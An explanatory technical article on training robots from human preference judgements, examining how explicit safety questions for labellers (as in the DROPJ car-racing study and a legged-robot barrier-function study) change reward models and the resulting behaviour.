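# Asking people about safety when training robots from human preferences

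## How robots learn from human judgements, and where safety enters the question

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine chooses each action using a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network or a planner. After each step it receives a number called the reward, and it gradually changes its policy to collect more reward in total. In a video game, the score supplies the reward. A robot that carries crates past people has no score, and engineers who write a reward by hand tend to leave things out. For example, a reward based only on delivery speed doesn't account for how close the robot comes to people.

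Preference-based reinforcement learning derives a robot's reward from people's judgements. A person, called a labeller, watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. A computer then fits a reward to hundreds or thousands of these choices. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A labeller asked which behaviour is "better" may be judging speed, smoothness, or the chance that somebody gets hurt, but the answer records only the choice. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) notes that research in this area has concentrated on matching people's preferences and has mostly left safety out of how the policy learns. One remedy is to ask labellers explicitly about safety, rather than about which behaviour is better overall. Whether that changes the resulting robot, and how much it slows the robot or adds to labellers'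 time, are empirical questions.

### From clips to a policy

Most later work follows a loop that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled up to neural networks. Three processes run at the same time. The current policy acts in a simulator, which produces recordings of its behaviour. A program cuts clips of one to two seconds from these recordings and shows them to a labeller in pairs. The labeller picks one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program drops the pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score each moment of behaviour so that the clips' total scores match the labellers' choices. The policy trains on those scores as if they were the real reward, and its changed behaviour supplies the next clips.

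Researchers have to keep collecting judgements throughout training. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start, using a simulated labeller, a program that answers in a person's place by looking up the simulator's true reward. The resulting policy for the game Pong sometimes played endlessly repeating rallies in which it avoided losing points but never scored any.

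The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $R(A)$ for the total score of clip A, summed over its time steps. The chance that a labeller prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

When two items have equal scores, the formula gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one item leads by 1, its probability is 0.73, and if it leads by 3, its probability is 0.95. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula from a hidden positive "strength" for each item. It calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences, and much stronger claims would be unwarranted.

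To fit the reward model, the computer adjusts it until the cross-entropy loss is as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \Big[\mu \ln P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu) \ln P(B \succ A)\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B, and ½ for a tie. Some methods use other fractions to make certain answers count for more. A choice that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that it gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a person can press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious.

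The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Comparisons therefore rank clips without setting a zero point, and a labeller who prefers one clip to another may consider both dangerous.

The 2017 study asked labellers to choose the clip "in which better things happen", and told them: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." A labeller who follows these instructions has to ignore the danger when a clip ends with a robot speeding towards a wall. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, describe an alternative called the regret model, which keeps the same formula but assumes that people judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. Under this model, speeding towards the wall counts against the robot immediately, even if the clip ends before it crashes.

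The same study gives an early comparison of human and computed answers. People answered 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task, and the hired contractors took three to five seconds on each. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the simulated labeller's to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they did clearly better. The researchers attributed this to having told people to put "standing upright" first. The Ant result rests on a single training run with human answers, but it suggests that a criterion named in the instructions can influence what the robot learns to do.

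### Two clips

An overall preference can hide a difference in safety, as in this invented example. A robot carries a box across a room where someone is working, taking 9 seconds with one near miss in clip A and 12 seconds with none in clip B. Suppose a labeller's overall judgement subtracts 0.2 for each second and 0.5 for each near miss. Clip A then scores −1.8 − 0.5 = −2.3 and clip B scores −2.4. The difference is 0.1, so the labeller prefers A with probability 0.52.

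If the same labeller is asked only which clip is safer, time no longer affects the answer. If the near miss has a weight of 2, the labeller calls B safer with probability σ(2) = 0.88. The labeller's overall answer barely shows this firm view about the near miss.

The near miss still lowers the probability that the labeller prefers A, which would have been 0.65 if the near miss had counted for nothing. A reward model is also trained on many pairs. Given two clips of equal length, one with a near miss, the same labeller picks the clean one with probability 0.62. Enough pairs like that will separate the weight the labeller gives to a second from the weight given to a near miss, but slowly, because distinguishing 0.62 from a coin toss takes roughly ten times as many answers as distinguishing 0.88 from one.

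The example also assumes that a near miss weighs more, or that people answer more consistently, when the question is about safety alone. An experiment would have to establish this. If the weight stayed at 0.5, a safety-only question would still remove the effect of time, but the gain would be much smaller.

### Reward, cost and a limit

Researchers in the neighbouring field of safe reinforcement learning use two scores: reward, which measures how well the robot does its task, and cost, which measures only unsafe behaviour. In the simulators where they test these methods, a program computes the cost. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026), for instance, adds a cost when a robot hits an obstacle, breaks a speed limit, rises above a set height, touches the ground with a limb that should stay off it, or leaves the permitted area.

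Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, write the resulting problem in its standard form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le d.$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy. $J^R$ is its expected total reward over a run, and $J^C$ is its expected total cost, with later steps counting slightly less in both. The cost limit, $d$, applies to the average across runs, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally have a run with a very high cost.

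An alternative to limiting cost is to subtract it from reward with a fixed weight $\lambda$ and maximise $J^R - \lambda J^C$. Any amount of danger is then acceptable if the reward is large enough, whereas a limit rules out cost above $d$ regardless of the reward and does not penalise cost below it.

A fixed penalty and a limit can lead to different policies even in the box-carrying example. Suppose the robot can choose only between the 9-second crossing with a near miss and the 12-second crossing without one. The slower crossing scores 0.6 lower on time, so the best policy always takes the fast crossing if the penalty per near miss is below 0.6, and always takes the slow one if it is above 0.6. Under a limit of one near miss per two trips, the best policy is an even mix of the two crossings, and no penalty makes that mix the only best policy. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints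 over fixed penalties in deep learning, proves that a fixed penalty can miss the constrained solution at every coefficient. In an experiment with a target of 70% on the constrained quantity, penalty weights across six orders of magnitude all missed the target. Among the weights that satisfied the constraint, the one that came nearest the target reached 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for a method that adjusts the weight during training.

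Results from simulated agents support this, with some qualification. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act from camera images, includes a learner that subtracts a weighted cost from reward. Weights between 0.1 and 2.0 produced widely different trade-offs, and even careful tuning gave no way to meet a stated cost budget. At a weight of 1.0, however, the learner earned the highest reward on two tasks among the methods that stayed within the budget. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a penalty on all predicted cost with a penalty only on cost beyond the remaining budget. In a small test environment, the agent with the second penalty earned more reward (0.769 against 0.633) at slightly lower cost (1.750 against 1.833).

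*ROSARL* (2023) argues that designers should aim for one better reward rather than add a second score. It derives a penalty for unsafe states that provably minimises the chance of entering them. This suits a designer who wants as little danger as possible, but is less useful to one who will tolerate a small amount. In all four of these comparisons, a program computed the costs, so the results don't show what people would say if asked.

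### Where safety can enter

People can pass a safety judgement to a robot in at least five ways. The table applies each to clips A and B.

| Way of asking | What the labeller faces | What training receives |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference, with safety left implicit | "Which clip is better?" | One choice that mixes speed and safety |
| Yes/no or graded safety answer | "Is clip A safe?" or "How safe is it, from 1 to 7?" | A judgement of each clip on its own |
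| Safety-only comparison | "Which clip is safer?" | An order of clips by cost |
| Stated reason | "Which clip is better, and why?" | A choice plus a tag such as "safe clearance" |
| Stop signal | No question; the person halts the robot | The moment at which the behaviour became unacceptable |

Leaving safety implicit works if people care about it enough. Lin and Brown prove a version of this for groups of labellers who want different things but all dislike unsafe behaviour. If the penalty for one unsafe step is larger than all other differences between any two clips combined, every labeller prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one, and a reward model trained on unlimited data learns the same ranking. In the box-carrying example, the three-second difference counts for 0.6 and the near miss for 0.5, so the condition fails and the faster clip is preferred.

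A yes/no answer supplies the zero that comparisons lack. Li and colleagues treat it as a comparison between the clip and an imaginary clip that sits exactly on the limit. If $\hat C$ is the learned cost, shifted so that the limit falls at 0, the two kinds of safety answer become

$$P(A \text{ is safe}) = \sigma\big(-\hat C(A)\big), \qquad P(A \text{ is safer than } B) = \sigma\big(\hat C(B) - \hat C(A)\big).$$

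Both together give the order of the clips and which side of the line each one falls on, but little information about how bad the worst clips are. Clips with costs of 0, 1 and 2 are in the same order as clips with costs of 0, 1 and 20, but the average is 1 for the first set and 7 for the second, and the limit applies to the average. Li and colleagues expect real costs to have this long tail, because a robot that has just hit one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble. A Bradley-Terry cost model would then underestimate the average and accept policies that exceed the limit.

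Researchers also mix these forms. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) asked people whether each of two driving clips was safe, and asked which one they preferred only if they judged both safe. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people choose the path they preferred and tag it with reasons, then trained the reward model to predict both the choice and the tags.

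Unlike the other forms of feedback, a stop signal comes when the person decides to give it. It marks the moment of danger, but someone has to be watching, and Kazantzidis and colleagues object that constant supervision during training is too much to ask of people. An intermediate option is to let people open a safety question when they choose. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) asked people sorting crates in virtual reality, "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" Some answered when a pop-up appeared, while others opened the question whenever they wanted.

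### Measured and perceived safety

Asking whether a robot is safe can mean asking whether it will hit someone or whether a person feels at ease near it. Measured safety is based on collisions, the robot's distance from a person, or the inverse of the time left before a collision, which rises from 0.1 when contact is ten seconds away to 0.5 when it is two seconds away. Perceived safety is how safe a person judges or feels the robot to be, and researchers usually assess it with a questionnaire.

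Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, tried to combine the two in one formula. Their index is based on the distance between person and robot, adjusted for the robot's stopping distance and scaled so that 0.46 metres counts as 0 and 3.7 metres as 1. The result is then raised to a power $\rho$, fitted to each person's own safety ratings. A stationary robot two metres away would therefore score 0.48 for a person whose $\rho$ is 1, 0.23 for someone whose $\rho$ is 2, and 0.69 for someone whose $\rho$ is ½.

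In one experiment, 61 participants, mostly students, either stood by as a mobile robot acting as a battlefield ambulance passed or rode on it as casualties. Their role affected how safe the robot seemed, and those who rode on it felt less safe with repetition, although it drove the same route in the same modes. The participants' mean age was 20, so the results tell us little about how large such differences are elsewhere, but they do show that distance and speed don't fully explain how safe people feel.

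Few studies of robots trained from human feedback measure how safe people feel. Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 publications and kept 20, all of which had real participants and measured both the people and the robot. Four of the 20 looked at robot actions that affect safety, such as collisions, and one measured perceived safety. This gap matters when labellers are asked explicitly about safety, because their answers are perceptions. A policy trained on those answers could make people feel safer without reducing collisions, or reduce collisions by braking so abruptly that it makes people nearby nervous.

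### What a fair test would hold fixed

When a robot trained with an explicit safety question hits fewer obstacles than one trained without it, the question explains the difference only if nothing else changed. Both robots should learn from the same clips, because a set with more near misses teaches a robot more about them, whatever the labellers are asked. Labellers also differ in how much a near miss bothers them, so the same people should answer with and without the safety question, in a balanced order, or each person should be assigned to one version at random. The learning method has to match too. If a researcher adds a safety question and also replaces a weighted sum with a cost limit, either change could explain the result.

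The number of answers also needs to be equalised, which is difficult, because more answers help on their own. On the simulated robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, training on 1,400 computed answers did slightly better than training on the true reward, and training on 700 nearly matched it. A labeller who says whether each of two clips is safe, and then which is better, gives three answers, while a plain comparison takes one. A study should report whether it equalised the number of pairs, the number of answers or the minutes spent, because each makes a different test.

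*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) held the number of preference questions at ten per task while varying how the program chose them and whether an explanation came first. Participants taught a robot to carry coffee while keeping away from a laptop and a person. The researchers had told them what the robot should achieve, which made it possible to score the learned reward against a known answer. As a result, the participants' answers drew little on their own sense of safety.

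Nayak and colleagues instead collected 350 answers from people, each with reasons attached, and trained reward models on the answers with and without the reasons. The clips, labellers and choices were therefore the same in both conditions. This isolates the effect of the reasons on what the reward model learns, but it cannot show whether asking people for a reason changes their choices, since everyone was asked.

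Much of the published evidence relies on simulated labellers, which make the labelling easy to control. A program that reads the simulator's cost counter gives answers that don't depend on the wording of the question or on any feeling of unease. These answers can show whether a learning method makes good use of separate safety labels, but human labellers are needed to test whether the wording of a question or the screen used to watch the clips changes the labels.

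## Asking whether each clip is safe before asking which is better

Kazantzidis and colleagues ask labellers for a preference only when both clips are safe, so a safe clip beats an unsafe one however fast or smooth the unsafe one was. They built a method called DROPJ around this rule and tested it on a car-racing video game with human labellers. The car almost never drove onto the grass after training with DROPJ, but it also covered less of the track. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the safety questions, because DROPJ also changes how much each answer counts in training.

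The idea began with single moves rather than clips. *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022) used a small grid game in which the agent dies if it steps into water. The agent offered two possible moves, and the labeller picked one and could warn that at least one of them was deadly. In 1,000 training runs with a simulated labeller, warnings cut the average number of deaths per run from 0.07 to 0.04. With warnings, the agent also asked more questions before acting (31 on average, against 26), which may explain some of the gain. In a further version, the agent asked about other possible moves after each warning, and deaths fell to 0.02 per run. Eight people used that version to train a small wheeled robot in about five minutes each, but they tried no other method for comparison.

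### How DROPJ trains a car

The game, Car Racing, shows a car from above on a track that changes with every drive. The car earns 10 points for each new patch of track and loses 1 for each step it spends on the grass or the kerb. The researchers used this score only to evaluate the finished driver, not in DROPJ's training.

They began by recording 600 drives, mostly careful ones with some deliberate mistakes. They then trained neural networks on these recordings to predict the next image from what had happened so far and the driver's latest action. The trained networks act as a rough copy of the game, known as a world model or learned simulator. In this experiment the original game stands in for the real world, and mistakes made in the copy do no damage.

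A person then makes ten drives of about 30 seconds in the copy, using the arrow keys and sometimes going onto the grass on purpose. A program cuts these drives into clips of 20 steps and pairs them at random. The labeller answers questions about each pair, and a reward model learns from the answers.

DROPJ then uses a planner as its policy, with no further training. As the car drives in the original game, the planner tries 15 action sequences, each 15 steps long, in the learned simulator and adds up the reward model's scores for each. The car carries out the first four steps of the highest-scoring sequence, and then the planner starts again.

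The five minutes of driving replace a much slower stage in an earlier method. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) had a computer search for informative clips and tested this with simulated labellers. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran the same method with a real labeller, the computer took more than three minutes to produce each 50-step clip. The labeller waited about four hours for the 75 clips used to train the method's best model.

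The person who makes the clips also decides which dangers appear in them. If the driver never left the road, the labeller would have nothing to call unsafe.

### The questions and their labels

The answers determine the label μ in the cross-entropy loss. Besides the usual 1, 0 and ½, DROPJ uses values in between, called soft labels. These depend on two weights that the designer chooses. The safety weight $w_s$ applies when exactly one clip is safe, and the default weight $w_d$ when both are. The main experiments set $w_s = 1$ and $w_d = 0.75$.

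| Is A safe? | Is B safe? | Preference | Label μ | Value in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | – | $w_s$ | 1 |
| No | Yes | – | $1 - w_s$ | 0 |
| No | No | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | A | $w_d$ | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | B | $1 - w_d$ | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Kazantzidis and colleagues call the safety answers "justifications" because they give the reason one clip is better than the other. In one of their examples, the car in clip A has barely moved, while the car in clip B has taken a turn well. Both clips are safe, and the labeller prefers B. Plain preference training would record this as 0, while DROPJ records it as 0.25.

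The labeller can also skip a pair, for instance when the learned simulator has produced garbled images. The researchers skipped pairs in which one car was leaving the road while the other was returning to it. Both clips contain driving on grass, so the yes/no question has the same answer for each, and the protocol would score them as equal. The researchers thought that this label would mislead the reward model.

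### What a label does to the reward

Write $g = R(A) - R(B)$ for the gap between the two clips' total scores. For a single pair, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dg} = \sigma(g) - \mu.$$

The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when $\sigma(g) = \mu$. Solving for the gap gives

$$g^* = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

The loss is therefore lowest at a gap of 1.10 when the label is 0.75, and at a gap of 2.94 when the label is 0.95. When the label is 1, no finite gap minimizes the loss. The slope $\sigma(g) - 1$ is negative at every gap, so training keeps widening the gap until training stops or other pairs pull the scores back. The slope flattens as the gap grows, and its magnitude is down to 0.007 at a gap of 5.

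The designer's weights set how much safety counts. A labeller who thinks grass is a nuisance and one who thinks it is deadly would both answer "no" to "Is this clip safe?", and their answers would affect the reward in the same way.

Plain preference training already gives a label of 1 when the labeller prefers a safe clip to an unsafe one. With $w_s = 1$, DROPJ keeps that label and weakens the labels on pairs where both clips are safe. If a labeller firmly prefers the faster of two safe clips, DROPJ uses a label of 0.75. Because the loss is linear in μ, this has the same effect as if one in four labellers had chosen the slower clip.

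When both clips are unsafe, the label is 0.5 and the fitted gap is zero, so the label doesn't record which clip was worse. If one car touches the grass for a single step and the other spends the whole clip there, the label pushes their total scores towards equality. Comparisons with safe clips can still teach the reward model that more grass is worse, but the labels on unsafe pairs work against this. The lost information matters most when every available plan is bad and the planner has to find the least bad one.

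### Results with one hazard

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues compared DROPJ with plain preferences, using 500 pairs for each. Their conference paper, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, reports averages over ten drives of 1,000 steps. The car scored 2,423 with plain preferences and 2,097 with DROPJ. The share of steps it spent on grass or kerb fell from 0.063, or about 63 steps per drive, with plain preferences to zero, to three decimal places, with DROPJ.

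The drop in score understates how much less track the DROPJ car covered, because the plain-preference car also lost points for its time on the grass. With those points added back, the plain-preference car covered about 249 new patches of track per drive and the DROPJ car about 210, or 16% fewer. Kazantzidis and colleagues saw the DROPJ car slow down carefully on turns, where the other cars often carried on and ended up briefly on the grass or spinning. They suggest plain preferences for an actual race and DROPJ for a city centre.

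Both differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0058 for the score and p = 0.0215 for the grass rate). These tests compare drives by the best trained model of each kind, so they account for variation between tracks but not between labellers or training runs.

For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional reinforcement learner on the game's own score. It reached about 2,800 but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training. The methods based on human feedback all trained inside the learned simulator, so they made no mistakes in the original game while learning.

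The safety questions added little time. The labeller spent 7.9 seconds on each pair with DROPJ and 7.4 seconds with plain preferences that allowed ties, or 66 minutes against 62 for the full set. One reason may be that the third question, "Which is better?", seldom came up. In a set of 600 pairs that two people labelled, both skipped 172. Of the other 428, 325 contained at least one unsafe clip, so the third question applied to only about a quarter. With clips like these, most of the training labels come from the safety answers.

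Kazantzidis and colleagues also narrowed the road after training. The plain-preference car could not stay on it unless they retuned the planner. The DROPJ car put staying on the road first and usually managed it even on very sharp turns, stopping if necessary. Stopping counts as safe in this game, though it wouldn't on a motorway. They also tried building the learned simulator from 25 recorded drives instead of 600. The DROPJ car's driving got only slightly worse, while the plain-preference car's worsened more. With ten recorded drives, neither car could do more than trivial driving.

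### What the theorem proves

The paper includes a theorem stating that reward models trained with safety justifications prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives, provided that $w_s > w_d > 0.5$. The proof uses the slope of the loss, whose size is the distance between the model's current prediction and the label. If a reward model gives each clip in a pair a probability of 0.5, the slope has a size of 0.5 for a safety pair with a label of 1, and 0.25 for a pair of safe clips with a label of 0.75. Safety pairs therefore have more influence on what the model learns.

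This is correct when the model is undecided. The extended version of the paper states that condition, but the conference version omits it. Later in training, the order can reverse. Once the model gives the safe clip in a safety pair a probability of 0.9, that pair pulls with a strength of only 0.1, which is weaker than the pull from a pair of safe clips about which the model is still undecided.

The larger problem is that the argument puts no bound on how often the car leaves the road. A small invented case shows why. Let $w_s$ be 0.95 and $w_d$ be 0.75, which meets the theorem's condition, and suppose that training includes two kinds of pairs:

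- Both cars stay on the road and one gets a little further. A gap of 1.10 fits this label.
- Both cars get equally far and one touches the grass. A gap of 2.94 fits this label.

If the reward model adds up these effects, a plan that touches the grass but gets three such increments further than the safe plan scores 3.30 − 2.94 = 0.36 higher, so the planner will choose it. Raising $w_s$ to 1 removes the fixed gap of 2.94, but the new gap depends on how long training runs and on the other pairs in the data.

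The conference paper's results test the condition. The researchers trained a model for each of 16 combinations of weights. Each cell below gives the average score, then the share of steps on grass or kerb.

| | $w_s = 0.6$ | $w_s = 0.75$ | $w_s = 0.9$ | $w_s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_d = 0.6$ | 446 / 0.475 | 1,082 / 0.214 | 1,272 / 0.131 | 1,986 / 0.002 |
| $w_d = 0.75$ | −235 / 0.509 | 1,014 / 0.192 | 1,332 / 0.117 | 2,097 / 0.000 |
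| $w_d = 0.9$ | −365 / 0.567 | −173 / 0.536 | 1,095 / 0.217 | 2,034 / 0.011 |
| $w_d = 1$ | −658 / 0.765 | −689 / 0.788 | 547 / 0.192 | 2,423 / 0.063 |

The bottom-right cell, where both weights are 1, is effectively plain preference training. Of the six cells that meet the theorem's condition, the car spent less time on the grass than with plain preferences in the three where $w_s$ is 1, and more in the three where it is lower. The rates in those last three were between 0.117 and 0.214, compared with 0.063 for plain preferences. Giving safety the larger weight therefore made the car safer than plain preferences did only when $w_s$ was 1.

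The size of the two weights affects the score even when they are equal. The score ranges from 446 when both are 0.6 to 2,423 when both are 1. This is surprising because a planner that picks the highest total would make the same choices if every reward were halved. A plausible explanation is that weak labels leave only small differences between good and bad plans, and errors in the reward model then outweigh them. These differences in score are large, though small ones between neighbouring cells may be noise.

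### Ranking several hazards

A yes/no answer treats all dangers alike. To separate them, Kazantzidis and colleagues made a harder version of the game with potholes, which slow the car down, and other cars that it can hit. The labeller names the most severe hazard that appears in either clip, then says which clip is better. If $w_h$ is the weight for that hazard, the label is

$$\mu = \begin{cases} w_h & \text{if the labeller prefers A,} \\ 0.5 & \text{if the labeller calls them equal,} \\ 1 - w_h & \text{if the labeller prefers B.} \end{cases}$$

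The suggested ranking is $w_{\text{car}} \ge w_{\text{pothole}} \ge w_{\text{grass}} \ge w_d$, where the default weight $w_d$ applies when neither clip contains a hazard. If the car in clip A hits both a pothole and another car while clip B contains no hazard, the labeller answers "car" and "B", and the label is $1 - w_{\text{car}}$.

This version keeps some of the information that the yes/no protocol discards. If clip A shows a brush with the grass and clip B shows a collision, both are unsafe, but the labeller can still prefer A. However, the safety answers no longer decide which clip wins, which was a safeguard in the yes/no protocol. The named hazard sets only the strength of the label, so if a labeller preferred the clip with the collision, the label would strongly reward colliding.

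The researchers used 1,000 pairs for the game with potholes and 1,500 after adding other cars. They measured the share of steps the car spent on grass, the share of passed potholes it drove over, and the share of passed cars it hit. The table shows how these rates changed. Weights are listed in the order default, grass, pothole, car. Setting them all to 1 makes every preference count equally, as in plain preference training.

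| Weights | Compared with | Grass | Potholes | Other cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 1, 1 (no cars) | 1, 1, 1 | Lower | Lower | – |
| 0.75, 1, 0.95 (no cars) | 0.75, 1, 1 | Lowest | Higher | – |
| 0.75, 0.95, 1 (no cars) | 0.75, 1, 1 | Higher | Near zero | – |
| 0.75, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| 1, 1, 0.98, 0.98 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Near zero | Higher | Higher |
| 1, 0.98, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Higher | Very few | None |
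| 1, 1, 1, 0.98 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Lower | Slightly higher | Higher |

With potholes but no other cars on the track, weakening the default label made the car safer on both counts. It also raised the score, because the car trained with equal weights kept getting stuck in potholes. With other cars on the track, the same change gave no clear benefit: the car hit fewer cars but drove more often onto grass and into potholes, and both settings scored slightly under 2,000. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest this is because labellers tended to reject clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if it hadn't reached it by the end. Such clips contain no hazard, so their labels use the default weight, and weakening it also weakened the early warning they provided.

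Prioritizing one hazard made the car worse at avoiding others. When grass had the highest weight, the car almost never left the road but hit the other hazards more often. It drove on the grass to keep its distance from potholes and other cars when grass had the lowest weight.

The formula for the gap suggests why such a small change in weight, from 1 to 0.98, might have this effect. A label of 1 pushes the gap to grow without limit, while a label of 0.98 sets a target of 3.89. The same size of change from 0.77 to 0.75 would move the target by only 0.11. A designer who treats the weights as a simple scale of importance could easily misjudge their effect.

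One hazard can also lead to another. When the researchers lowered the weight on collisions to 0.98, the car also drove over slightly more potholes, because a collision often pushed it into one. They hope that common tasks will eventually have standard weights for operators to adjust. For now, the evidence for any particular setting is thin, since the paper shows the spread of crash rates in plots and reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

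### The people behind the answers

One labeller gave the answers for the main results. A second, who understood the protocol equally well, later answered the yes/no questions for the same 600 pairs from the one-hazard game. Excluding pairs that either labeller skipped, the two disagreed on about 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the pairs without one. A car trained on the second labeller's answers scored 2,086 and never touched the grass.

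The agreement is encouraging, but both labellers were informed and applied the same detailed rules to a hazard that is easy to see. Even so, the second labeller mostly treated driving close to the edge as safe, while the first had called it unsafe or skipped it. This difference affected the driving, and the car trained on the second labeller's answers approached the edge slightly more often.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also corrupted the first labeller's answers to see which ones mattered. When they changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the DROPJ car's score fell a little and its grass rate stayed near the minimum, while the plain-preference cars deteriorated badly. Errors in pairs with an unsafe clip did far more damage. DROPJ partly withstood error rates of up to 10% but broke down after 15%. The two labellers' 2% disagreement is well below that level, but labellers who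 know the task less well, or who face dangers that are harder to spot, could exceed it.

### Separating the question from the weight

The experiments in the conference paper support the claim that the car drove more safely when training discounted preferences between two safe clips. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the safety gains "stem strictly from justifications". The experiments don't show that asking about safety changed anybody's judgement.

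Under the labelling rules, DROPJ and plain preferences produced the same ordering of clips. In the plain-preference condition, the labeller already preferred a car that stayed on the road to one that touched the grass. When both cars stayed on the road, the labeller's preference under DROPJ was always the same as under plain preferences with ties. The safety questions determined which pairs kept a full-strength label, so setting both weights to 1 turns DROPJ back into plain preferences.

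The safety questions could have a larger effect on labellers who don't already put safety first. In the earlier box-carrying example, the labeller slightly preferred the faster crossing despite its near miss. If the same person called that crossing unsafe and the slower one safe, DROPJ would reverse the answer and record a clear preference for the slower one. The car-racing experiments don't test a case like this.

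Separating the effect of the safety questions from the effect of the weighting would require at least two more comparisons. Researchers could test the questions by asking one group the safety questions and another a general preference question, letting both groups judge by their own standards, and training on full-strength labels from each. They could test the weighting by asking only the general question, having someone else mark the pairs that contain an unsafe clip, and softening the labels on the rest.

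As of October 2026, no published study appears to have randomly assigned people to a safety question or a general one and trained a policy on each group's answers. Some studies come close. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares conditions that differ only in the wording of the preference question, and learns rewards from the answers. The questions direct people towards the quality of the decisions or the immediate outcomes, and none asks about safety. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) uses clips of self-driving cars, but varies what people understand their preferences to be for. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the explanations name a feature such as the robot's distance from a person, but people are then still asked for a general preference.

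## Asking for a preference and a safety rating on a walking robot

In the car-racing game, safety answers changed how much each comparison counted in training. They can also decide which behaviour a robot tries next, which matters more when every trial uses a real machine. *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) used them this way on a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, that had to walk between obstacles to a goal. A user said which runs they preferred and whether each run was safe. The researchers used the answers to tune four numbers in the robot's safety controller, not to train a neural network. After tuning, the robot walked through gaps where a more cautious setting had failed to make progress. However, the researchers never tuned the robot without safety labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

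### How a barrier function limits speed

A basic steering rule directs the robot toward the goal without accounting for obstacles. A safety filter checks the rule's commands 20 times a second and changes each one as little as possible to meet a safety condition. That condition uses a control barrier function, $h$, which is positive when the robot is safe, zero on the boundary of the safe region and negative beyond it. Here $h$ is the gap between the robot and an obstacle, minus a margin that is largest when the robot faces the obstacle.

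In its simplest form, the condition is

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number. As the robot nears the boundary, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the robot has to approach more and more slowly. A robot that starts out safe therefore stays safe, a property that *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) calls forward invariance.

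A larger $\alpha$ lets the robot keep its speed for longer. The A1's top speed in these experiments was 0.3 metres per second. If it walks straight at an obstacle at that speed, it has to start slowing when $h$ is 0.6 metres with $\alpha = 0.5$, but not until $h$ is 0.06 metres with $\alpha = 5$.

This reasoning assumes that the robot knows exactly where the obstacles are and walks exactly as commanded. Cosner and colleagues added three parameters to allow for errors:

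$$\dot h - \varphi k^2 - a - b\|\mathbf{v}\| \ge -\alpha h.$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the command (forward speed and turning rate), and $k$ measures how strongly commands affect $h$. The parameter $\varphi$ allows for imperfect walking, while $a$ and $b$ allow for errors in the estimated obstacle positions. When the robot walks straight at an obstacle, $k$ is 1 and the condition becomes a speed limit:

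$$v \le \frac{\alpha h - \varphi - a}{1 + b}.$$

Raising $\alpha$ makes the robot bolder, and raising any of the other three parameters makes it more cautious. The robot has to stop when $h$ falls to $(\varphi + a)/\alpha$.

If $a$ and $b$ are large enough to cover the worst possible measurement error, the researchers can prove a bound on how far the robot will stray past the boundary. In simulation, a setting chosen this way was safe, but the robot made no progress. They therefore used a person's answers to choose the four values.

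### One estimate from two kinds of answer

The program gives each setting, meaning each combination of the four values, a utility $r$ that stands for how good the user finds the resulting behaviour. It starts from the assumption that similar settings have similar utilities. The statistical model, a Gaussian process, also keeps track of how uncertain each estimate is. For settings A and B, the two kinds of answer have these probabilities:

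$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{c_p}\right), \qquad P(A \text{ is safe}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(A) - \beta}{c_o}\right).$$

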